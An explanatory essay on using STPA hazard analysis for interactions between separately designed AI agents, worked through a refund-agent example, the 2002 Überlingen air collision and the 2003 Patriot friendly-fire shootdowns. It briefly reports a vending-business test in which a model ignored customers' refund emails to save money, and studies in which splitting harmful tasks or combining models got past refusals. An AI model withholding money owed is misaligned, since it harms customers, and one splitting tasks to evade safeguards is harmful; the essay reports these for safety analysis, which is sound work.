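# Hazard analysis for interactions between separately designed AI agents

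## Hazard analysis and how STPA works

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it causes any. Engineers use it on aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants, and its oldest methods date from the 1940s. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of MIT developed a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to find, among other things, accidents that can happen even when no part of the system has broken. AI agents can cause accidents of this kind. The term "AI agent" now usually means a language model that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through software tools and using the result to plan the next step. A group of agents can cause harm even if each one passes every test its developer gives it, which makes STPA a candidate for analysing how they interact.

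Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a version of this mathematically. They model an agent as a rule that takes the record of its inputs and results so far and returns its next action, which is to run a program, send a number to another agent, or stop. An agent counts as safe in isolation if no input leads it to run a program from some dangerous set. They show that some pairs of agents run a dangerous program even though each agent is safe in isolation. For example, an agent that runs a dangerous program only when another agent sends it a particular message will pass every test in which it works alone.

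A tester could examine the whole group at once, since mathematically it is one bigger agent, but its size makes an exhaustive check difficult. If memory limits allow each agent N different contexts, n agents have up to N^n combinations of contexts, and an exhaustive check may have to follow the run for that many steps. Three agents with a thousand contexts each have up to a billion combinations.

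The proof establishes that such groups exist, but not how often they occur. Franco and Gershenson cite two relevant experiments. Jones and colleagues combined language models that tended to refuse a task when asked alone. The combination produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the single models. Kothamasu and colleagues split harmful tasks into innocent-looking pieces and gave each piece to a fresh session. The models refused 88 to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17% of the divided ones. In both experiments, a person deliberately sought the bad result. The figures therefore show that the whole can be unsafe even when the parts appear safe, but they provide little evidence of how often agents cause such results by accident.

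*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that organisations that deploy agents test for behaviour that emerges between them, even where each agent has passed its own evaluation. Such tests are laborious. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that the tester has to assemble all the agents as they will run in practice and let them interact over many rounds, because these failures take time to develop. Hazard analysis can begin on paper, before the agents are assembled.

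### From broken parts to inadequate control

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace the two classic hazard analysis methods to military technology and the Apollo programme. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst breaks the system into components, lists the ways each could fail and follows the consequences up to the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts with the accident and works back through the failures that could cause it, joining them with AND where several must occur together and with OR where one is enough. Both methods suit accidents like the tank rupture in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) STPA handbook, in which moisture corrodes and weakens the metal, the tank ruptures under pressure and the fragments injure people. A barrier anywhere along this chain of events would prevent the injury.

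Leveson and Thomas list the assumptions behind analyzing a system's components separately. Each component must behave the same way in the system as it does when examined alone. There must be no feedback loops between components, and their interactions must be simple enough to study two at a time. Assigning probabilities also requires failures to be random, which software and human failures are not.

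The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 did not fit these assumptions. Its software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. The legs shook as they unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered a landing, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) finds that each part behaved as intended: the legs deployed as planned, the vibration was within its design limits, the signal went to the computer as required, and the software followed its specification. An analyst listing component failures would therefore have found none in this sequence.

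Another of Leveson and Thomas's cases more closely resembles interactions between separately designed agents. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to tow the cars off. Unlike the lander's engineers, who all worked on one spacecraft and could have consulted each other, the rental company and the ferry operator had no shared project in which anyone would have raised the problem.

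Leveson's alternative to the chain of failures is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she published in the early 2000s. It treats safety as a matter of control. An accident happens when nothing enforces a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well. Controllers, which may be people, programs or organisations, are responsible for enforcing these constraints. A controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. It has a process model, which is its picture of the state of the process, and a control algorithm, which is the rule it uses to choose an action based on that picture. On the lander, false feedback ("landed") made the process model wrong, so a control algorithm that worked perfectly gave the fatal command. STAMP still includes broken parts, as one of several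 causes of inadequate control.

STPA applies this model before an accident, and a related method, CAST, applies it after one. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and more, at lower cost. However, they are describing their own method, and these comparisons don't show how well its findings predict real harm.

### The four steps, on an agent that issues refunds

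Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent answer customers' emails and issue refunds. Reid and colleagues mention a real customer-service agent with refund authority at SiriusXM, the American radio company.

STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned will not accept. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, who adapted the method to an agent that manages a calendar, find the losses by listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what each of them values and turning the answer round. Their user values privacy, and loses it when the agent moves a meeting and tells colleagues about the medical appointment that caused the clash. In the shop, the owners value their money and the customers value getting back what the shop owes them. That gives two losses:

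- L-1: the shop loses money it did not owe.
- L-2: a customer goes without money the shop owes.

From losses the analyst moves to hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions, and here there are two of those as well:

- H-1: payments to a customer exceed what the shop owes [L-1].
- H-2: a refund remains unpaid after the date the shop promised [L-2].

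H-1 is not yet a loss, because an honest customer may send the surplus back, but in the worst case the customer keeps it. H-1 also doesn't mention any component. "The agent misreads an email" would be a cause, and Leveson and Thomas warn that listing causes this early makes the analyst overlook others. Inverting the hazard gives the system constraint that payments to a customer must not exceed what the shop owes. The analyst must also decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, so the wind is outside the system and the hazard is the release of radioactive material.

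The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which authority runs down and feedback runs up. In this example, the shop's support manager is at the top, sets the refund rules and can suspend the agent. The agent is below the manager and sends refund orders to a payment service, which moves the money. The payment service reports completed refunds to the shop's order record, where the agent can read them, and the manager gets a summary once a week. Customers' emails enter from the side as information, because a customer can set off a refund by asking for one but has no authority over the agent. An arrow shows that a path exists for a command, not that the command will be obeyed. Even a sketch like this can expose a flaw, in this case that the weekly summary reaches the manager too late to stop an afternoon of wrong refunds.

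Next, the analyst asks in what circumstances each control action would lead to a hazard. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, and the table shows how each applies to the agent's power to pay customers.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The agent does not issue a refund when the customer has returned the goods in time | H-2 |
| Given | The agent issues a refund when an earlier refund for the same order is pending | H-1 |
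| Given too early, too late or out of order | The agent issues a refund before the warehouse has checked that the parcel contains the goods | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The agent keeps a monthly credit running after the shop has repaid the full sum | H-1 |

The last entry uses a monthly credit because duration matters only for actions that continue over time. A single payment would leave that cell empty. Leveson and Thomas hold that the four types are complete. A refund of the wrong amount, for instance, falls under "given". Every entry states a context because issuing refunds is the agent's job and is unsafe only in certain circumstances. The context describes the actual situation, and the next step covers what the agent's process model contained at the time.

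The refund that never comes seems a realistic entry in the table, though it may look like the least likely one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers a test by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated vending businesses. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54, while the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, refunded $655. In one run, Opus 5's reasoning was that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes), since there was no clear penalty.

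The last step is to write loss scenarios, causal stories that explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could go wrong on its way to the process. The Opus 5 run is a ready-made scenario for the withheld refund. The emails had arrived and the process model was accurate; the fault lay in the control algorithm, so better feedback would have changed nothing. The double refund is more likely to come from a bad process model. Written out in full, its row of the analysis reads:

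| Part of the analysis | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Loss | L-1: the shop loses money it did not owe |
| Hazard | H-1: payments to a customer exceed what the shop owes |
| Unsafe control action | The agent issues a refund when an earlier refund for the same order is pending |
| Loss scenario | The payment service takes two days to complete a refund, and the order record shows only completed ones. The customer writes again on the second day. The agent finds no refund in the record and issues another |
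| Constraint on the agent | The agent must not issue a refund while an earlier refund for the same order is pending |
| Constraints on the rest of the system | The order record must show pending refunds. The payment service must reject refunds that together exceed the price of the order |

No component has failed in this scenario. The payment service is slow but within its terms, the record works as designed, and the agent is responding to a customer with a fair complaint. Another scenario involves no unsafe control action. The agent sends one order, and the payment service executes it twice.

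Doshi and colleagues argue against relying on the agent's instructions to enforce the shop's constraint, and place the rules in separate software that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The rules can block a sequence of actions, require it, allow it, or hold it until a person confirms. The shop might block a second refund, require a notice to the customer after each payment, allow small payments, and hold large ones for the manager. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of their calendar agent using Alloy, a tool that searches every possible run up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found runs in which private data flowed into outgoing email. With the rules, it found no such runs, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. The test checked a model of an agent with a narrow job. They chose a narrow job because it is hard to state precise safety requirements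 for an agent that may do anything.

### What the method takes for granted

The shop's analysis went smoothly because the analyst could see the whole control structure, knew what each controller was and how it worked, and could have the order record changed when the scenario required it. Thomas, following the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, lists four conditions for controlling anything: a goal, a means of acting on the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. An analyst who uses STPA to make a system safe needs the last three as much as the controllers inside it do.

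Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, including a tool that warns of sepsis in preterm infants, and found that STPA's concepts and steps worked with a few adaptations. Each case involved a single AI system with its developers and users, so the study did not cover interactions between separately designed agents. These are agents whose training, instructions or ownership nobody coordinated. Two such agents may differ in one of these respects and share the others.

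When agents are trained separately, the analyst knows less about the controllers. An autopilot's control algorithm is in its specification, but a trained model's has to be inferred from its behaviour. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, notes that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network. If a second agent comes from another developer, the analyst also has to work out how each agent will interpret the other. For example, a customer's agent might write to a shop's agent and get the reply "refund processed". If the customer's agent takes this to mean that the money has arrived, it will stop asking. If it thinks the shop has only logged the request, it will ask again the next day and may collect the double refund shown in the table.

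When agents have separate instructions, the analyst loses sight of the whole structure, even if all the agents run on the same model. Suppose the shop's delivery team has its own agent, with instructions to compensate customers for damaged parcels. A customer whose lamp arrives broken writes to both agents. Each refunds the price of the lamp, as its instructions allow, so the shop pays twice. Extensions of STPA search directly for such combinations of control actions. A diagram showing both agents would also reveal the problem, but someone has to think of drawing it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, found that companies rarely connect agents on purpose, but that agents working for different people still meet through shared documents, calendars and code. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of teams in which each user has their own agent, concludes that this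 arrangement can itself create coordination problems that matter for safety. Its examples of what such agents share are a computing cluster's job queue, the queue of changes waiting to enter a code base, and a group food order.

When agents have different owners, no single organisation can impose constraints on all of them. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp complains to both the shop and the bank, where another agent handles disputed card payments. The bank's agent reverses the charge and the shop's agent issues a refund, so the customer again gets the price back twice. The shop's analyst may foresee this and write the right constraint, that only one of the two may pay. In the delivery team's case, the shop could enforce it by giving both agents one record to check, but it has no authority over the bank. Reid and colleagues add that an organisation generally cannot inspect the design,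 settings or current state of another's agent, that its own logs and monitoring stop at the boundary between them, and that it cannot take back a payment on its own authority once the money has reached the other organisation. Within a team, a lead agent can settle who does what, but *Worse Together* notes that systems that arise on their own do not always have one.

### Three tiers of governance

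Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as two or more agents that "can affect what each other does or knows". The link may be a message, a call from one program to another or a file system both can write to. Two copies of the same agent meet the definition, and so do two agents whose owners have never heard of each other.

They sort these systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents, as when an insurer runs every agent in its own claims-processing pipeline. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In one of their examples, a business's trusted customers accept its terms of use and then connect through AI browsers, which are programs that use websites on a person's behalf. Open environments have no central authority. A customer's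 agent belongs in this tier if the business has not established who the customer is or cannot count on the customer to keep to the terms.

For the refund agent, the tier determines how the shop can apply the constraint its analysis produces. If the shop owns every agent, it can build the constraint in. If it deals with customers who have accepted its terms, it can add the constraint to those terms and have the common infrastructure enforce part of it. In the open tier, unless other parties voluntarily adopt a standard, the shop can guard only its own side, by treating each message as untrusted and checking every claim before it pays.

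A system can also change tier without its owner changing anything. Reid and colleagues caution that a service built for human customers is easy to misclassify as being under singular governance. Once a customer has an agent write their emails to the shop, the system contains a controller that the shop neither chose nor governs, but the shop's diagram still shows a person writing them.

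## The Überlingen collision: two controllers giving opposite orders

A 2002 collision between two aircraft had the same structure as the double refund by the shop's agent and the bank's agent, but with people and simple automation in place of AI. At 21:35:32 UTC on 1 July, a Tupolev TU154M airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona hit a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels, near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The collision killed all 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing, 71 people in total. Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed both flights from their recorders, the radio traffic and the radar data in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

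Two systems keep airliners apart. Air traffic controllers assign each aircraft a height and a route. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a unit on board each aircraft, covers the cases that the controllers miss. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, explains how it works. A TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and continuously computes the time left until the closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it calls out "traffic, traffic" when less than 48 seconds remain, and the pilots should look for the other aircraft but not change height. At 35 seconds, it orders them to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. Pilots should respond at once, without asking controllers for permission.

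### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles over Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. One controller was working in the Zurich control centre while another rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years at quiet times. That night the working controller also had to guide an unexpected Airbus into Friedrichshafen, which meant moving back and forth between two screens ten feet apart.

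Planned maintenance had shut down Zurich's main telephones and its visual alarm for converging aircraft, and a programming error had disabled the backup line. A controller in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, saw an alarm about the two aircraft and rang Zurich three times without getting through. The controller could have warned the crews on the emergency frequency, but the rules required Karlsruhe controllers to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own area.

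The BFU's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, set out the final minute second by second.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic | |
| 43 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The crew starts down. TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent | |
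| 34 | | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down | |
| 33 | The copilot points out the order to climb. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the order to descend |
| About 20 | | | Warns the Tupolev of traffic on its right at 36,000 feet |
| 22 to 12 | | TCAS orders a faster descent, and the crew complies | |
| 13 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent by radio | Is dealing with the Airbus on another frequency |
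| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller's first message took nearly eight seconds, so the Tupolev's crew heard the order to climb just as the controller was finishing the order to descend. The copilot who pointed out the contradiction had no official function on this flight and sat behind the others. The crew seems to have wavered for a moment. The pilot flying pulled the column back, and the descent stopped steepening. One second later the controller, who had received no acknowledgement, repeated the order to descend, and two seconds after that the pilot pushed the column forward again.

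### Two plans that would each have worked

The controller planned to move the Tupolev down and leave the Boeing at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev lost 1,110 feet before the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed more than a thousand feet overhead. Ordering a descent was reasonable, but the order came late. The BFU lists the lateness among the immediate causes, because by then the controller could no longer ensure the prescribed separation.

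TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Switzerland's dissenting statement, which the BFU printed with its report, cites a simulation in which both crews follow their first TCAS orders accurately and pass at a safe vertical distance. The collision depended on the Tupolev's crew following the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

The states that took part in the investigation disagreed about what else to blame. Switzerland wanted to add that the Tupolev went below its assigned height of 35,000 feet, still descending at about 1,900 feet per minute. Stopping at that height would have left a margin of only 110 feet, since the Boeing was at 34,890 feet when they collided. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew, who were on the same frequency and could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend, had a real chance of avoiding the collision. But to act on what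 they heard, they would have had to overrule their own TCAS because of a radio message to another aircraft, which their manual did not allow. Russia also pointed out that the controller had warned the Tupolev's crew of traffic on the right when the Boeing was on the left, which can only have made things harder for them.

Each crew was following its airline's procedures. The Tupolev's flight manual called obeying air traffic control the most important way to avoid a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator's manual followed a US circular that clearly required pilots to obey TCAS. A guide from the maker of TCAS called the system a backup to air traffic control but also instructed pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted.

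"Backup" can mean a spare that gives way to the main system, or a last resort that takes over when the main system has failed. The FAA account traces this ambiguity back decades. A 1978 design document required the forerunner of TCAS not to interfere with air traffic control. At a 1992 congressional hearing, the US pilots' union asked for a last resort whose warnings pilots would always obey. A TCAS supplement to the aircraft manual gave the typical altitude change as 300 to 500 feet, which controllers would hardly notice, but the Boeing at Überlingen descended more than twice that far.

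The agreed rules that applied to everyone left open whom to obey when two orders conflicted. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators found the regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, ambiguous enough that national regulators and equipment makers interpreted them differently. The two crews, which belonged to the federated tier, had separate training, instructions and owners.

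### The near miss in Japan and the new rule

This kind of accident can also happen between aircraft with the same owner. On 31 January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, two Japan Air Lines aircraft almost collided near the city of Yaizu. A controller in Tokyo confused their flight numbers and gave a climbing Boeing 747 an order to descend that was meant for a cruising DC-10. The 747's TCAS then ordered a climb, but its crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. The DC-10 was also descending, on the orders of its own TCAS. The crews could see each other, and the 747's pilots dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, seriously injuring seven passengers and two cabin attendants. The Überlingen collision happened at night, and both crews' last-second manoeuvres came too late.

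Japanese investigators had spent months preparing recommendations to ICAO that pilots should always comply with a TCAS order, and issued them a few weeks after the Überlingen collision. In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to give TCAS orders priority over controllers' instructions. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow a TCAS order even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

The BFU's reason for this priority is that TCAS issues an order only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and by then the crew may not have time to check with the ground. The Japanese case supports this, since the controller there had given the order to the wrong aircraft.

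The BFU later asked ICAO for uniform rules, for checks that all users respond to TCAS in the same way, and for TCAS orders to go automatically to controllers on the ground. It also asked Switzerland for minimum staffing in Zurich, procedures for maintenance work and redundant telephones.

### The control structure, one controller at a time

In STPA, the Zurich air traffic controller, the two TCAS units and the two crews all count as controllers. A diagram of the control structure would have ICAO and the national regulators at the top, with the airlines and the managers of the Zurich centre below them. The Zurich controller gives orders to both crews by radio, each TCAS unit gives orders to its own crew, and the crews control the aircraft. Two links run sideways, one between the TCAS units and one, by telephone, between Zurich and Karlsruhe. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using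 Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) includes a similar diagram for ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system.

The Zurich controller gets feedback from the radar and from the crews' reports. The diagram has no arrow from TCAS to the ground, so the controller can learn of a TCAS order only from a busy crew. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, while the controller was occupied with the Airbus. Until then, the controller's process model had the Boeing staying at 36,000 feet, and the controller gave both the second order and the traffic warning based on that belief.

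Management was also at fault. The Zurich centre's rules allowed a controller to work alone only if the communication systems and the visual alarm were working, and that night neither was. In its dissenting statement, Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, asked how management could have tolerated a single controller under those conditions.

The loss is the death of people on board, and the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the prescribed separation. All four types of unsafe control action occur:

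| Controller | Type | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karlsruhe controller | Not given | Does not warn the crews when Zurich fails to answer |
| Zurich controller | Too late | Orders a change of height when it can no longer ensure the prescribed separation |
| Zurich controller | Given | Orders the Tupolev to descend when the Boeing is about to descend |
| Boeing's TCAS | Given | Orders a descent when the Tupolev's crew is obeying an order to descend |
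| Boeing's crew | Given | Descends when the Tupolev is descending |
| Tupolev's crew | Kept up too long | Continues to descend after its TCAS orders a climb |

Basic STPA can therefore describe the accident. But the actions in several of these entries are unsafe only because of what another controller is doing, so the analyst has to think of that other action to write the entry. Turning the entries into constraints one by one also gives poor results, because the useful constraint concerns the relation between the orders. "The Zurich controller must not order a descent when the other aircraft is about to descend" is impossible to obey without knowing what TCAS is about to order. "The Boeing's crew must not descend when the Tupolev is descending" would have pilots second-guessing TCAS, which ICAO's rule now forbids.

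### STPA-Teaming

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024), an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, extends STPA to look for such relations. The extension is called STPA-Teaming. Related earlier work includes *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (Placke, 2014) and STPA-Coordination, which deals with decision-makers who depend on one another.

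Kopeikin starts by describing how controllers can be related. The description includes whether they are people or machines, whether one supervises the other, whether their aims agree, and whether they exchange messages, only observe each other or have to predict each other. It also includes whether their makers designed them together or they "meet in field". The two TCAS units at Überlingen were designed together, while the two crews met in the field.

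The description then covers nine dynamics, which are ways controllers work together or ways their relationship changes. All nine have some counterpart at Überlingen, though identifying them takes hindsight.

| Dynamic | Meaning | At Überlingen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers arrange their actions with each other | The TCAS units chose opposite directions, without the Zurich controller |
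| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies part of a loop that another needs | Karlsruhe had the alarm, and Zurich had the radio contact |
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers' process models agree | The Zurich controller believed that the Boeing was staying level |
| Shared authority | Several controllers can command the same thing | Zurich and TCAS could both order a change in the Tupolev's height |
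| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another | Munich handed the Tupolev to Zurich five and a half minutes before the collision |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes | After a TCAS order, a crew may leave its assigned height without permission |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The ranking of controllers changes | A TCAS order should outrank the ground for as long as the conflict lasts |
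| Dynamic membership | Controllers or the things they control join and leave | The unexpected Airbus arrived |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear and disappear | Maintenance cut the telephone line |

Kopeikin and colleagues used the framework to sort 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. In this sample, systems still being designed had more of these dynamics than systems in service. The sample was not representative, so it cannot reliably establish a trend, but it shows that engineers are proposing machines that share and exchange authority much as human teams do.

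STPA-Teaming then changes the third and fourth steps of STPA. In the third, the analyst looks for unsafe actions by each controller and also for unsafe combinations, which are control actions by two or more controllers that are hazardous together. The analyst examines gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority, which the refund agents can illustrate. In a gap, the shop and the bank each leave the refund to the other and the customer gets nothing. In an overlap, both pay. A transfer can go wrong if the shop passes the complaint to the bank and then pays anyway before the bank takes over. In a mismatch, the shop believes its decision is final while the bank believes it can reverse that decision.

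In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios that could produce each unsafe combination, checking the causes inside each controller, as in ordinary STPA, and then the nine dynamics. For example, authority over a refund might be clear on paper, but a broken link might prevent one agent from learning that the other has used that authority.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose two controllers can each give two control actions. Each controller either gives or withholds each action, so there are four yes-or-no choices and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. For each combination, the analyst asks whether it would lead to a hazard in any context.

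Timing adds more cases to the list. An action that lasts for a while has a start and an end, so there are four ways to pair the start or end of one such action with the start or end of another. Either event in a pair can come first, which makes eight orders to check.

A system of n controllers, each with k actions, has 2^(nk) combinations of given and withheld actions. Ten controllers with two actions each have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, even without counting differences in timing. An analyst who spent one minute on each combination would need almost nine years of full-time work.

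Kopeikin therefore uses an algorithm that automates part of the search and keeps the number of cases manageable through abstraction, which means treating many cases as one. For instance, an analyst might first ask only whether anybody in the team gives each action. With two actions this leaves four cases, however many members the team has. The analyst can then look at who gives which action only where a case looks dangerous. However, a group of cases can look safe while containing one that is not, as when "somebody refunds the lamp" sounds like a good outcome but includes the double refund.

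### Überlingen with hindsight

This example applies the method with hindsight. It treats the two crews as the controllers, and climbing and descending as their actions. Seven of the 16 combinations are impossible because they have a crew climbing and descending at the same time. The other nine fit in a small table, for the context in which both aircraft are at the same height and will reach the crossing point together.

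| | Boeing descends | Boeing stays level | Boeing climbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tupolev descends | Hazard | Apart | Apart |
| Tupolev stays level | Apart | Hazard | Apart |
| Tupolev climbs | Apart | Apart | Hazard |

In the worst case, the hazard arises whenever both crews do the same thing, though two aircraft descending at very different rates might still miss each other. Neither crew can rule this out by its own choice, since every row and every column contains a hazard, so something has to make the crews do different things.

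The controller's plan put the aircraft in the top middle cell, and the TCAS plan put them in the bottom left one. Both cells are safe, but one crew followed each plan, so the aircraft ended up in the top left cell. Either a rule to always obey the controller or a rule to always obey TCAS would have prevented this collision, provided both crews had followed the same rule.

One row of the analysis might then read:

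| Part of the analysis | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe combination | The Zurich controller orders the Tupolev to descend and TCAS orders the Boeing to descend when the two are converging at the same height |
| Loss scenario | The controller does not know of the TCAS orders. The Tupolev's crew also receives an order to climb, but its manual ranks the controller above TCAS. The Boeing's manual ranks them the other way round |
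| Constraint on the crews | Every crew must follow a TCAS order when it conflicts with an order from the ground |
| Constraints on the rest of the system | All manuals and training must give the same priority. Controllers must learn of a TCAS order as soon as a crew receives it |

These constraints closely match the BFU's recommendations, which is to be expected of an analysis written afterwards. Knowing how the collision happened made it easy to choose the two crews as the controllers and height as the thing to control. An analyst working in 2000 would also have had to consider turns, speeds, handovers between centres and every other aircraft on the frequency, and the table above would have been one of many.

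Some of the necessary evidence existed before the collision. The designers of collision avoidance had worried about interference with air traffic control since at least the 1970s, and the near miss in Japan involved almost exactly the combination that later proved fatal. Getting the constraint adopted would have been the hard part. Neither airline could have met it alone, because a rule about whom to obey works only if both crews follow it, and it took ICAO to set one for both.

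*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) also applied STPA-Teaming, in this case to an early concept for military aircraft that communicate by laser. Each aircraft has to keep its beam pointed at the other while both are moving, so the link depends on close coordination. Bishop found ways the link could be lost through poor coordination as well as through broken components, and used them to make design recommendations. Because the system was still a concept, the findings could not be checked against real losses.

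## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: systems that relied on each other's signals

At Überlingen, two aircraft collided because their crews followed conflicting orders. Less than nine months later, in the first weeks of the Iraq war, American missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, though no conflicting orders were involved. In the better documented case, the battery's crew fired partly because they weren't receiving a signal that the aircraft's crew believed they were sending.

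The batteries were part of Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a battery as a set of launchers, a radar and a crewed control station. Computers calculate the height, speed and course of each object on the radar, classify it as a friendly aircraft, a hostile aircraft or some type of missile, and show the crew the result as an icon on a screen.

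At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and shot it down, killing the pilot and navigator. In early April, Patriot's computers classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and two interceptors hit the aircraft, killing its pilot.

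*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets during the main combat phase. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18% of the 11, were friendly aircraft. An American jet also fired on a Patriot radar that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile system, but nobody was hurt.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, cites figures that make the two shootdowns less surprising. They come from the Defense Science Board, which investigated Patriot's performance for the US Department of Defense. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in airspace covered by some 60 Patriot units, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computers had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in a thousand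 for a missile, they would have raised nine true alarms and 41 false ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong more than four times out of five.

### Why the battery fired on the Tornado

The main finding of the RAF's Board of Inquiry was that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its rules for self-defence, but that no single cause was to blame. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, reported this to Parliament. McCarthy lists the contributing factors the Board identified.

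One factor in the shootdown of the Tornado was the way Patriot recognises anti-radiation missiles. Its computer considers an object's flight path and whether it identifies itself as friendly, among other things. The Army uses Patriot all over the world, so the criteria were broad enough to cover many kinds of missile. The Tornado was making a combat landing, staying high until it was near the base and then diving steeply towards the runway, and the dive met the criteria. The Board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the missiles it expected to face in Iraq.

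The Tornado's dive alone would not have led to the shootdown if the aircraft had identified itself. Military aircraft do this through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a coded signal and a device on the aircraft automatically returns a code. Coalition aircraft used two versions, an unencrypted one called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but it received no reply from the Tornado. The navigator had checked the aircraft's IFF switches at the proper times, and they were set correctly. The Board deduced that the aircraft's IFF system had a fault, most likely a power failure, and learned that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit.

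The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, and the Board thought this made a misidentification more likely. McCarthy also treats Mode 1 as a missing second check. But there is no evidence that the Tornado responded to any IFF interrogation during its mission. If the power failure disabled the whole IFF system, Mode 1 would have failed along with Mode 4, and loading the codes would not have saved the aircraft.

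Because of poor communications, the crew had no other way to identify the aircraft. The equipment that would have connected the battery to its battalion headquarters was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by voice, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of friendly traffic. The rules of engagement still allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to recognise a false alarm. The Board did not fault the crew, though it believed that the computer might have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

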